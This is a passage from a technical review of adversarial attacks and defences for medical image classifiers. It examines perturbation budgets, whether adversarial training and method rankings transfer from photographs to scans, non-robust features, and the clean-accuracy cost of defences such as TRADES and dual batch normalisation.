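| Lesion size (pixels) | Contrast | L2 change | Change per pixel (grey levels) | Within L2 budget of 1.5 | Within L-infinity budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 25.5 | Yes | No |
| 40 × 40 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 7.7 | Yes | Yes |
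| 100 × 100 | 0.03 | 3.0 | 7.7 | No | Yes |
| 6 × 6 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 102 | No | No |

An L2 budget protects large or bright lesions but lets an attacker erase small, moderately faint ones. Under an L-infinity budget the area makes no difference, so an attacker can erase a faint shadow across half a lung. Halving the scan's width and height reduces the first nodule to 5 by 5 pixels and the L2 change to 0.5, so a radius that was safe for the full-sized scan may be large enough to erase the nodule from the smaller one.

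Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that a model with a correct proof of robustness can keep its answer when a small change turns one handwritten digit into another for a human reader. They made such changes by, for example, finding the most similar image of a different digit and copying parts of it. One model had a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity budget of 0.4. On altered digits within that budget, it agreed with human readers 60% of the time when a program had made the changes and 12% of the time when people had made them by hand.

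A budget of 0.4 is very large, about 102 grey levels, and Tramèr and colleagues used digits because no other image task had models that were robust to changes of that size. They argue that the same conflict exists for more complex photographs but isn't visible yet because the models are not robust enough. It may appear sooner in medicine, where the evidence for a diagnosis can be much fainter than a pen stroke. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) contains a mild example in a photograph. At 16/255, an attack erased the kerb beside a bobsled and added faint shapes to the white background. The label was still correct because the picture still showed a bobsled, but in a scan the diagnosis may depend on an object that faint.

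### Who decides whether the label has changed

A label-preserving change is one that leaves the correct answer the same. Writing O(x) for the answer that a trusted reader gives to image x, the condition is

O(x + δ) = O(x).

A budget is safe for an image only if it is smaller than the smallest change that breaks this condition. A single budget for a whole dataset has to be safe for the image with the faintest decisive lesion.

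No simple norm can exactly separate changes that preserve the diagnosis from changes that alter it. Tramèr and colleagues show that finding a distance measure that always puts images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as the diagnostic task itself. Anyone who had such a measure could diagnose a new scan by finding the nearest labelled one.

People have to decide which changes count as small, but they are usually asked whether a change is visible when they should be asked whether it alters the correct reading. Dong and colleagues, for example, define the perturbation budget as the bound that keeps a change imperceptible. Brightening a scan visibly changes it but leaves the reading the same. If someone cleanly removes a nodule, the correct reading changes, but a radiologist who never saw the original would not notice.

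Balli and colleagues state a better condition, that human readers should give the altered image the same score as the original and mark the same location. They had such readings for the original images, with scores from 0 (no object) to 3 (object certainly present). But they do not report asking the readers to score the altered images, so they too assume that the condition is met.

Many medical labels come from a biopsy or from what happened to the patient later. If an attacker erases a tumour from a scan, a model that answers "no tumour" is wrong by the biopsy label, even though no radiologist could find the tumour in that image either. It seems fairer to judge the model by what the image still shows, and to treat the altered scan as a forged record that the hospital has to catch by other means.

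Radiologists also disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings, so a reasonable test would mix altered and unaltered scans and check whether readings of the two versions differ more often than two readings of the same scan. The altered scans would have to include deliberate attempts to change the diagnosis. In the digit experiment, the automated method changed the human label in 37% of cases at a budget of 0.4, while people altering the images by hand changed it in 88%. A test with only the automated changes would have made the budget look much safer than it was. Such tests are expensive because they need expert readers for every task and budget.

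### Other ways to set a budget

Stating the budget in physical units would at least give it the same meaning on every window. Ten HU is 1.7 grey levels on the chest window and 32 on the brain window. Choosing the number is difficult, partly because scanner noise depends on the software as well as the patient and the dose, which makes it a poor reference. In *Fully automated image quality evaluation on patient CT*, iterative reconstruction reduced noise by 24% to 47% on four scanners compared with the conventional method, and a deep-learning denoiser reduced it by 50% to 53%. A hospital that tied its budget to noise would have to roughly halve the budget after installing the denoiser, even though the tumours had not changed. Fundus photographs, microscope slides and ordinary MRI scans have no equivalent of the Hounsfield unit.

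A region-specific budget would allow only tiny changes inside a lesion and larger ones elsewhere, which directly addresses the erased nodule. It requires someone to outline every lesion first, which is feasible for a test set but not for a new patient, whose lesions the model is supposed to find. Healthy scans are harder, because they contain no lesion to outline and an attacker could use the looser budget to draw one anywhere. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery* (2024) describes a related attack that uses a smooth mask to confine the visible change to one clinically relevant region, and alters that region to change a nodule's predicted malignancy.

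That attack sets its budget in the measurements the scanner records before a computer reconstructs the image. This is a step towards the third option, which is to limit the attacker to changes that a real scanner could produce. The budget could then be a range of doses, patient movements or contrast settings. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* uses a range of gamma corrections. If at least 90% of randomly corrected copies get the same answer, its theorem guarantees that this remains the most common answer for every gamma value from 0.39 to 1.82, before allowing for rounding. This kind of budget is probably the most useful for ordinary variation between scanners, because its limits correspond to settings that a radiographer would recognise.

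Defining small changes by the artefacts a scanner could produce is less useful against a deliberate attack, because someone who edits the finished image can make changes that no scanner would produce. A small change in the raw measurements can also become a large one after reconstruction. Realistic artefacts don't always preserve the label. Noise in a simulated low-dose scan can hide a small nodule, so a radiologist would still have to check which simulated scans remain readable.

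## Whether robustness on photographs carries over to medical images

A hospital that picks a defence from the photograph literature is assuming that it will also work on scans, slides and fundus images. The argument for this assumption has four premises:

- medical networks have the same weakness as photograph networks;
- the same training removes it;
- the methods that do best on photographs also do best on medical images;
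- hospitals have enough labelled images for the training to work.

If medical networks share the weakness and the same training removes it, adversarial training is worth trying on scans, whichever version turns out best. Choosing a method from a photograph leaderboard also requires the ranking to hold on scans. Dong and colleagues are sceptical, arguing that differences in dataset size, image features and tasks make it difficult to transfer defences directly from photographs. In their own benchmark, they transferred defences this way with mixed results.

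### Are medical images easier to attack?

Undefended medical classifiers fail under attack, as photograph classifiers do, and Ma and colleagues claim that the medical ones are easier to attack. One of their classifiers separated X-rays of collapsed lungs from X-rays with no finding. Its accuracy fell from 93.99% to 0.56% under 20 steps of PGD at a budget of only 0.3/255. With four classes instead of two, accuracy fell from 84.26% to 0.08%. They say that attacks on photograph classifiers often need a budget above 8/255. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) repeats the view that minimal changes are often enough to fool a medical model.

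The comparison with photographs is unfair because it mixes two kinds of attack. Ma and colleagues took their figure for photographs from an earlier paper on targeted attacks, which succeed only if the network gives one particular wrong answer. In their own tests, any wrong answer counted. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, making a network call a cat a teapot is much harder than making it call the cat anything other than a cat. With two classes, the two kinds of attack are equally hard because there is only one wrong answer.

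A better comparison uses the same network design and attack on both kinds of image. Researchers trained VGG16, an older standard network, to recognise cancer on lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI, and to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They then attacked the models using PGD with a budget of 0.004, which is about one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 93.6% to 6.4% on MRI. On the photographs it fell only from 86.1% to 71.9%.

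This supports Ma and colleagues, but CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels, and the same L-infinity budget usually does more damage to a larger image. The researchers also rescaled the medical images to unit variance. If they applied the budget after rescaling, the same budget would correspond to a different number of grey levels for each kind of scan. So medical networks are vulnerable too, and may well be more so than networks trained on photographs, but these comparisons don't show that the medical content of the images is the reason.

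Ma and colleagues also found that attacks are easier to detect on medical images than on photographs. They trained detectors to recognise attacked images from the values inside the network, and the detectors reached an AUC above 98% on all three medical datasets. They note that leading detectors for photographs often score below 80% against some attacks. However, the attacks in these tests targeted only the classifier, whereas an adaptive attacker would also try to fool the detector.

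### Five proposed causes

Ma and colleagues partly blame rich biological textures, which they argue draw the network's attention to large areas unrelated to the diagnosis and so give an attacker more pixels to exploit. Chen and Luo (2024), in *Adversarial-Robust Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging via Domain Assimilation*, describe the same effect but attribute it to "monotonic" textures. Texture doesn't explain much if rich and monotonous textures are both said to have this effect.

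Dong and colleagues suggest that attackers can exploit anatomical structures that look alike in every patient. They also use the similarity of medical images to explain why adversarial training raised the AUC of their chest X-ray network on unaltered images from 71.0% to 73.6%. Both effects are possible, but separating them would require an experiment that varies the anatomy and keeps everything else fixed.

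Ma and colleagues consider oversized networks the most important cause. They found that the loss of a ResNet-50 rises much more steeply around a medical image than around a photograph, and they attribute this to using a complex network for a simple task. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues tested this idea in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (2022), using chest X-rays, skin images and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show cross-sections of the retina. They compared CBR-LargeT, a plain five-layer network, with four ResNets of 8 to 50 layers. Without a defence, all five networks scored between 95% and 98% on unaltered images.

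The table gives their accuracy (%) under PGD. The tests used budgets from 0.01 to 10, so the unit is probably one grey level.

| Training | Images | Budget | CBR-LargeT | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chest X-ray | 1 | 88.4 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary | Skin | 0.1 | 92.6 | 53.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 | 43.6 |
| Ordinary | OCT | 2 | 78.4 | 55.9 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 36.1 |
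| Adversarial | Chest X-ray | 10 | – | 82.1 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 61.1 |
| Adversarial | Skin | 1 | – | 82.4 | 74.5 | 80.0 | 74.9 |
| Adversarial | OCT | 4 | – | 47.3 | 62.6 | 57.1 | 68.0 |

Rodriguez and colleagues advise anyone who lacks the resources for a defence to choose the smallest network that is accurate enough. Their results for undefended networks support this only weakly. ResNet-8 does better than the deeper ResNets on all three tasks, but going from 20 layers to 50 makes no consistent difference. The largest gap is between CBR-LargeT and all the ResNets, so a network's design may matter more than its size. Rodriguez and colleagues also chose the budget at which the gap between the best and worst undefended networks was widest, so the table exaggerates the differences between them.

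After adversarial training, the smallest ResNet is the most robust on chest X-rays and skin images, but the largest is the most robust on OCT. The researchers suggest that the defended network with the highest clean accuracy is likely to be the most robust. Their results include exceptions, such as ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, which had the second-highest clean accuracy of the four networks (89.90%) but the lowest accuracy under attack.

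Because labelled scans are scarce, developers often start from a network trained on photographs and adjust it to the medical task. Chen and Luo think the mismatch between the two kinds of image makes the resulting network more vulnerable. They put two small modules in front of the pretrained network to give greyscale scans colours and textures closer to those of photographs, and they add a loss that penalises changes to the original texture. They tested this on brain MRI, chest CT, chest X-rays and breast ultrasound with four gradient attacks, including PGD, and report that it made the attacks much less effective. However, the attacker's gradient also has to pass through the added modules, so the improvement could have causes other than a smaller mismatch. A direct test would compare the same network with and without pretraining.

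Small datasets are another possible explanation, and Dong and colleagues list them among the features that set medical imaging apart. The results of Ma and colleagues don't fit this explanation well. Their fundus classifier, trained on 75,397 images, kept 1.15% accuracy under FGSM at 1/255, while their skin classifier, trained on 18,438, kept 29.98%. The tasks differ, so this doesn't rule out an effect of dataset size, but a large dataset did not protect the fundus classifier.

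Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) provide a useful check on these explanations in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*. They trained four networks from scratch, each with fewer than a million weights, on 50 images per class from seven MedMNIST datasets. One was ZACH-ViT, a transformer (a network that relates the patches of an image to one another) that ignores where each patch lies. They attacked the networks with ten steps of PGD and averaged the results over budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. On the pneumonia X-rays, the AUC of ZACH-ViT fell from 81.3% to 23.1%, and the AUCs of the other three networks fell to between 14.1% and 30.9%.

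The weakness therefore requires neither an oversized network nor pretraining on photographs. Either could still make it worse, because an average over four perturbation budgets doesn't show how small a change is enough to cause an error.

Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero also report how much of its clean performance each network kept. ZACH-ViT kept 92% under blur, noise, compression and similar corruptions but only 18% under PGD, so tolerance of ordinary image problems is a poor guide to tolerance of an attack. ABMIL, another of the four networks, kept the most under PGD (30%), partly because it started lower on most tasks. On blood cell images, its score fell from 0.232 to 0.102 under attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. TransMIL kept a much smaller share of its score but ended slightly higher, falling from 0.634 to 0.108.

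### Does adversarial training work on medical images?

Dong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with five methods, using PGD with a budget of 8/255 to generate the training attacks. Besides plain adversarial training and TRADES, they used:

- MART, which gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies;
- MPAdvT, which its developers designed for medical diagnosis and which trains on several kinds of perturbation;
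- HAT, which tries not to push the decision boundary further from an image than necessary.

The table shows accuracy (%) on unaltered images and under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training | Fundus, 2 classes: clean | Attacked | Fundus, 4 grades: clean | Attacked | Skin, 2 classes: clean | Attacked | Skin, 3 classes: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.3 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 64.9 | 1.6 | 60.0 | 0.1 |
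| Plain adversarial training | 58.8 | 42.1 | 46.7 | 28.3 | 61.2 | 34.8 | 52.0 | 20.9 |
| TRADES | 62.1 | 25.4 | 44.6 | 12.5 | 62.3 | 18.9 | 52.9 | 12.7 |
| MART | 55.0 | 49.2 | 42.5 | 36.7 | 61.1 | 32.3 | 49.6 | 14.0 |
| MPAdvT | 59.5 | 42.7 | 47.3 | 29.8 | 61.2 | 35.7 | 52.8 | 22.5 |
| HAT | 62.5 | 20.0 | 46.7 | 1.7 | 68.6 | 22.3 | 57.1 | 12.5 |

Every adversarial training method does better than no defence, but the best score under attack is still below 50% on all four tasks.

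Even these scores may overstate how useful the defences are. A program that gave every fundus image the same grade would be immune to attack, and its accuracy would always equal that grade's share of the test set. If the most common grade made up more than 36.7% of the images, a program that always chose it would beat every defended ResNet-18 in the four-grade test under attack. If the share were above 47.3%, it would also beat them all on unaltered images, where they score 42.5% to 47.3%. Such shares are plausible, since Dong and colleagues describe medical datasets as typically imbalanced.

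The network trained with MART on two-class fundus images may also be giving nearly every image the same answer. Its accuracy is 55.0% without an attack and still 49.2% at 8/255, which fits that explanation, but accuracy alone can't show whether it is correct.

Balanced accuracy avoids the problem. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* reports it for adversarially trained networks on five MedMNIST tasks, and the table gives the values (%) before and after AutoAttack at 4/255.

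| Task | Guessing | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue, 9 classes | 11 | 76.1 | 57.5 |
| Pneumonia on X-ray, 2 classes | 50 | 83.7 | 73.9 |
| Retinal OCT, 4 classes | 25 | 72.6 | 59.0 |
| Organs on CT, 11 classes | 9 | 73.7 | 67.9 |
| Breast ultrasound, 2 classes | 50 | 74.8 | 64.8 |

All five networks stay much more accurate than guessing, which is better evidence that adversarial training works on medical images than the fundus results are. However, the budget is half that in Dong and colleagues' table, and MedMNIST images are much smaller than clinical scans. AutoAttack also has to be adapted for two of the tasks because they have only two classes.

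Results on full chest X-rays are less encouraging. Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise 14 diseases, using plain adversarial training at 8/255. Under PGD, its AUC fell from 71.4% to 67.1% at 1/255, 53.1% at 4/255 (close to chance) and 35.5% at 8/255 (well below chance). Rodriguez and colleagues found that a defended ResNet-8 kept 82.1% accuracy on chest X-rays at a budget of about ten grey levels. The difference may be because their task was much easier, with undefended networks scoring about 97% on unaltered images, or because their attack was weaker.

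In the VGG16 experiment, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by up to 42.9 percentage points on CT, 35.7 on mammograms and 73.2 on MRI. The gain shrank as the attack budget grew. Training with too large an attack budget prevented the network from learning, as also happened with plain adversarial training on the COVID-19 CT scans. A training budget used for photographs may therefore fail on a medical dataset even if the method is suitable.

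Defended models score highest on segmentation. Dong and colleagues trained U-Net, a standard segmentation network, to outline skin lesions and lungs, then attacked it with PGD at 8/255. Without a defence, the attack reduced the Dice index from 88% to 14% on skin lesions and from 99% to 25% on lungs. With plain adversarial training, the index under attack was 69% on skin lesions and 86% on lungs, and scores on unaltered images were within two points of those without the defence.

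Some of that success on lungs may come from their uniform anatomy. Lungs are large and lie in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a network could get a fair score by drawing an average pair of lungs, largely regardless of the image. Skin lesions vary much more in shape and position, and the defended score for them is 17 points lower. The evaluation also used only PGD, which had overestimated robustness in some of the survey's classification tests.

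### Does the ranking of methods hold?

Wang and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and found TRADES about three percentage points ahead of plain adversarial training. Dong and colleagues used the same network design, attack and budget on four medical tasks, and found TRADES 8 to 17 points behind on all of them. At least for these two methods, the ranking on photographs did not carry over to these medical tasks.

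The ranking also varies within medical imaging. Dong and colleagues repeated the four-grade fundus test and the three-class skin test with two other networks, the lighter MobileNetV2 and the much larger Wide-ResNet. The table shows accuracy (%) under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training | Fundus: MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 | Wide-ResNet | Skin: MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 | Wide-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
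| Plain adversarial training | 24.2 | 28.3 | 41.5 | 23.2 | 20.9 | 31.8 |
| TRADES | 25.0 | 12.5 | 42.8 | 23.7 | 12.7 | 32.3 |
| MART | 26.8 | 36.7 | 40.3 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 33.8 |
| MPAdvT | 27.0 | 29.8 | 43.7 | 25.5 | 22.5 | 34.0 |
| HAT | 27.5 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 27.3 | 12.5 | 34.7 |

On the fundus images, HAT ranks last with ResNet-18 and first with Wide-ResNet. MPAdvT ranks second with both, and the order of the other four methods reverses from one network to the other. A developer who chose a method from the ResNet-18 results would pick MART, which ranks last with Wide-ResNet.

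Dong and colleagues conclude that robustness correlates strongly with network capacity. Wide-ResNet does have the best score for every method, but capacity can't explain the reversal, because HAT also comes first with MobileNetV2, the lightest of the three networks. They suggest that TRADES and HAT do worse on ResNet-18 because these methods generate their training attacks differently from plain adversarial training and MART. But the methods differ in this way on every network, so this can't explain the reversal on its own.

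A change in procedure may partly explain why HAT scores 1.7% with ResNet-18 but 43.9% with Wide-ResNet. The fundus test set has 240 images, so 1.7% corresponds to four of them. No whole number of images gives 43.9%, since 105 would be 43.8% and 106 would be 44.2%. That score is probably an average over several runs, or comes from a different test set. If the ResNet-18 score comes from a single run, HAT may have failed to train properly that time.

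HAT's lead with Wide-ResNet is also too small to rely on. All five methods score within 3.6 points of one another on the fundus images, and the sampling error on each score is about six points either way if the test set has 240 images. However, HAT leads on both datasets with both added networks, which makes a real advantage more likely. Sampling error can't explain the gap between 1.7% and 43.9%, and the cause of that gap will remain unknown until someone repeats the ResNet-18 runs.

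### Are there enough data?

Adversarial training probably needs more images than ordinary training, because the network has to learn the right answer for the region around each image as well as for the image itself. CIFAR-10 provides 50,000 training images, whereas Dong and colleagues had 960 fundus images, an average of 240 for each grade of retinopathy.

Their results don't show how much dataset size mattered, because they didn't vary the number of images. The larger networks were not obviously at a disadvantage. Wide-ResNet had the highest scores on the fundus images, even though a network of that size could easily memorise 960 of them. For chest X-rays, Dong and colleagues took 8,000 training images from a public collection of 112,120 to save computing time. The effect of dataset size could therefore be measured on existing data, at least for common diseases. A single hospital may never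 have enough images of a rare disease to measure it.

Large pretrained models offer a possible way round the shortage, because they can apply what they learned from one collection to another. Dong and colleagues took a version of CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, that had been pretrained on radiology images. They fine-tuned it with attacked X-rays from one collection, MIMIC, and tested it on three others without further training. With FARE, the most robust of the three fine-tuning methods, 20 steps of PGD reduced the AUC as follows:

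| Test collection | Unaltered (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 86.6 | 69.4 |
| ChestX-ray 14 | 70.2 | 54.1 |
| PadChest | 62.7 | 50.5 |

The adversarially fine-tuned CLIP model kept about half of its advantage over chance (an AUC of 50%) on CheXpert, a fifth on ChestX-ray 14 and almost none on PadChest, which includes many rare diseases. Dong and colleagues' conclusion that robustness generalises effectively to other databases is therefore too generous. The comparison also has no CLIP model fine-tuned without attacks, so it doesn't show how much robustness the adversarial fine-tuning added. The survey's general perturbation limit is 8/255, but it gives no separate limit for this test.

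### A model that answers questions about images

*SafeMed-R1* reports much higher robustness for a four-billion-parameter vision-language model. Its developers fine-tuned the model on 71,333 image-question pairs covering eight kinds of medical image, and tested it on another 17,662. Under PGD attack, the version that writes out its reasoning fell from 94.25% accuracy to 25.14% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only from 91.47% to 84.45% with adversarial fine-tuning.

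The paper doesn't give the budget of the test attack, so the attack's strength is unclear. The training attack took five steps with a budget of 0.01 and altered the numerical codes the model computes from its input, rather than the pixels. The developers acknowledge that they attacked the images only with PGD and did not try an adaptive attack on the model's reasoning.

Two other results suggest that the test attack was not very strong. If the questions have four possible answers, guessing would give 25% accuracy. PGD drove the two-class classifiers of Ma and colleagues to 0% or close to it, far below guessing, so an attack that only lowers accuracy to about 25% may just be making the image uninformative. The same model without medical fine-tuning also kept 59.50% accuracy under PGD, down from 78.00%. Either ordinary fine-tuning created much of the weakness, or the attack worked poorly on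 the original model.

The developers also credit written reasoning with improving robustness. Under attack, the version that reasons first scored about two points higher than the version that answers directly (82.27%), but slightly lower on unaltered images. The attack may also have been weaker against the reasoning version, because it had to influence a long passage of text before the model reached its answer. An attack aimed only at the final answer, with more steps and a stated pixel budget, would help distinguish between these explanations.

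### An experiment to test the remaining premises

Medical networks, like photograph networks, are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and adversarial training reduces this vulnerability, though far from completely. Little evidence shows that the methods that work best on photographs also work best on scans. It is still unclear whether hospitals have enough data and what causes any extra vulnerability in medical networks.

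One experiment could address most of this by training the same network on photographs and on chest X-rays, with the same image size and number of classes. The X-ray task could be to separate images with any finding from those with none, which would use the whole collection of 112,120 images. Researchers would train on 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 images of each kind, starting from both random weights and weights pretrained on photographs. Comparing five training methods, with five runs for each combination of conditions, would require 300 networks. Varying the training budget or network size would require more.

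The test would use AutoAttack, adapted to two classes, with perturbation budgets starting at a fraction of a grey level, and would report balanced accuracy. With 4,000 test images of each kind, the sampling error on a score near 40% would be about ±1.5 percentage points, compared with ±6 for the fundus images.

Each proposed cause would produce a different result. If small datasets make medical networks vulnerable, both kinds of network should become more robust as the training set grows. If pretraining is responsible, the gap between X-rays and photographs should shrink when training starts from random weights. If the networks are too large for the medical task, smaller ones should narrow the gap. If the gap persisted through all these changes, that would suggest that the images themselves are responsible. The five runs would also show whether the ranking of the methods is stable enough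 to compare between photographs and X-rays. Testing the trained X-ray networks and undefended ones on CheXpert and PadChest would then show how much of the added robustness remains on images from other hospitals.

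## What a defence costs when nobody attacks

Most scans a hospital's model processes will be unaltered, so a defence affects most patients only through the model's accuracy on unaltered scans (clean accuracy). Adversarial training usually lowers this. In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, plain adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on the two-class fundus task. The size of the loss varies widely between studies, and a few report no loss.

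### Non-robust features

A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps predict the diagnosis but that an attacker can reverse with a change within the perturbation budget. Suppose a network measures 100 faint, independent patterns in each scan. Each has an average value of +0.2 in diseased patients and −0.2 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1, so the sign of a single pattern gives the right diagnosis only 58% of the time. The average of all 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1, and its sign gives the right diagnosis 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift every pattern by 0.4 in the wrong direction reduces this to 2.3%.

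The same scans might also contain one large feature, such as the outline of the heart, that gives the right diagnosis 85% of the time and is too big for the attacker to reverse. A network that uses only this feature is 85% accurate with or without an attack. Adversarial training pushes the network towards using only this feature, which raises accuracy under attack from 2.3% to 85% but lowers clean accuracy from 97.7% to 85%.

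*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits this explanation to two earlier works on photographs. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness must conflict for certain data distributions, and Ilyas and colleagues attributed the conflict to non-robust features. Whether a medical task has this conflict depends on how much of its useful information is fragile, so neither result means that every medical task has it.

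In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues measured this on five MedMNIST tasks with a method from Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a network on each task. For each training image that the network classified correctly, they picked a class at random and altered the image with 100 steps of PGD to move the network's prediction towards that class, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. They then labelled the altered image with the random class.

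To a radiologist, the resulting images would look like ordinary scans with random labels. Only the patterns that the attack had reversed still matched the labels. Mouton and colleagues trained a new network from random weights on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels. Its balanced accuracy was 59.24% on colon tissue, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. It was also well above chance on the other three tasks, so non-robust features carry diagnostic information.

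Mouton and colleagues describe these features as noise-like patterns that people can't interpret. But the experiment counts a feature as non-robust if a small change can reverse it, whether or not it has a medical meaning. A real sign of disease, such as the slight loss of contrast in an early stroke, also counts as non-robust if it is faint enough. Adversarial training would teach a network to ignore that sign along with the meaningless patterns.

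### The cost on five medical tasks

Mouton and colleagues then trained networks with TRADES, which discourages the use of non-robust features, at a budget of 4/255. These are the networks that kept 57% to 74% balanced accuracy under AutoAttack. The researchers also tested them without an attacker, on unaltered images and on MedMNIST-C, which adds artificial corruptions such as blur, noise, compression and contrast changes to the same test images. The table gives balanced accuracy (%) for the two tasks with the largest reported changes.

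| Task | Training | Unaltered | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue (PathMNIST) | Ordinary | 88.55 | 24.89 |
| Colon tissue (PathMNIST) | Adversarial | 76.08 | 45.78 |
| Retinal OCT (OctMNIST) | Ordinary | 82.90 | 27.72 |
| Retinal OCT (OctMNIST) | Adversarial | 72.60 | 60.90 |

Across the five tasks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 points. On most tasks, it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points. Even so, it classified only 46% of corrupted tissue images correctly, which is too few to be useful to a pathologist. It also took about ten times as much computation as standard training.

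The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, the chest X-ray task, where the adversarially trained network did not do best on corrupted images. Even the network trained only on non-robust features held up well there, possibly because a pattern that an attacker can easily reverse may still survive random damage. In the example with 100 patterns, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each pattern lowers accuracy only from 97.7% to 92.1%, because most of the noise averages out. The attacker's smaller shifts don't average out, because they all point the wrong way.

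Mouton and colleagues shrank all the images to 32 by 32 pixels. Few small lesions remain visible at that size, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much fine detail a defended network would miss on a full-sized scan. They also didn't train any of the networks on corrupted images, and acknowledge that doing so might narrow the gap. A hospital worried about blur and noise could try that first, since it takes less computation than adversarial training.

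### The cost on photographs

Papers on defences usually report the clean accuracy of the defended model but not that of an undefended one. *VanillaBench* compares 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard with the best undefended model on the same photographs and, where possible, with an undefended network of the same design. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. The last column covers only models with an exact match.

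| Photographs and budget | Defended models | Loss against the best undefended model | Loss against the same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 (30 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |

The last column better estimates the accuracy lost to the defence itself, because the best undefended model may also be larger or trained on more data. The estimate may still be too low, because about a quarter of the defended CIFAR models used extra training data, and the undefended ImageNet scores often come from training recipes that have since been improved.

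CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes instead of ten, and the loss of accuracy is nearly twice as large. This fits the idea that fine distinctions depend more on fragile features. If so, a defence would harm disease grading more than disease detection.

The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. On RobustBench, the average clean accuracy of defended ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. The most robust defended model scores 62.12% under AutoAttack and 78.80% on unaltered photographs, compared with 91.0% on unaltered photographs for the best undefended model. RobustBench's newest entries date from 2024, so these figures exclude later methods.

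One recent method lets the designer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains on a mixture of unaltered images and images attacked at several budgets. With one such mixture, a ResNet-18 reached 92.08% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than a point below the undefended accuracy in *VanillaBench*. Its robust accuracy was 80.44% at 2/255 and 43.45% at 8/255. The TRADES network of Wang and colleagues, also a ResNet-18, had a clean accuracy of about 84% and a robust accuracy of 48.10% at 8/255 under AutoAttack. If the two attacks were equally strong, the newer method traded about five points of robust accuracy at 8/255 for about eight points of clean accuracy.

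### Dual batch normalisation

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) make the strongest claim that a medical defence does not reduce performance on unattacked images, in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*. Their method changes the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network using averages taken over the training images. Attacked and unaltered images produce different averages, so a single set fits neither well. During training, dual batch normalisation uses one set for unaltered images and another for attacked images, while both kinds of image share all the remaining weights.

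Han and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 191,027 chest X-rays, and on much smaller sets of knee MRI slices and lung CT patches. The attack used in training could change each pixel by at most 0.005 of the intensity range, or about 1.3 grey levels. With ordinary batch normalisation, adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC on the two small datasets and lowered it less on the X-rays. They found no significant difference in AUC, sensitivity or specificity between an undefended network and one trained adversarially with dual batch normalisation.

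This test could have missed a real loss, because the main X-ray test set had only 202 images and Han and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001, rather than the usual 0.05. Only 2.4% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and the adversarially trained networks were less accurate and less stable at detecting it than the undefended one. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the network with dual batch normalisation performed almost as well as the undefended one but was slightly worse at recognising an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse.

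A more basic problem is that somebody has to choose which set of averages each new scan will pass through when the network is in use. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that nothing indicates whether an image has been attacked. The set for unaltered images gives good clean accuracy but poor robustness, and the set for attacked images does the opposite. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024), a network that sent every test image through the set for attacked images scored 61.84% on clean images and 22.51% under AutoAttack at 16/255. A network trained on the same mixture with a single set scored 93.70% and 0.48%.

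Han and colleagues attribute the good clean accuracy to one set and the robustness to the other. A hospital can't have both unless it can first reliably detect which scans an attacker has altered. Dong and colleagues nevertheless list the method as improving robustness without lowering clean accuracy.

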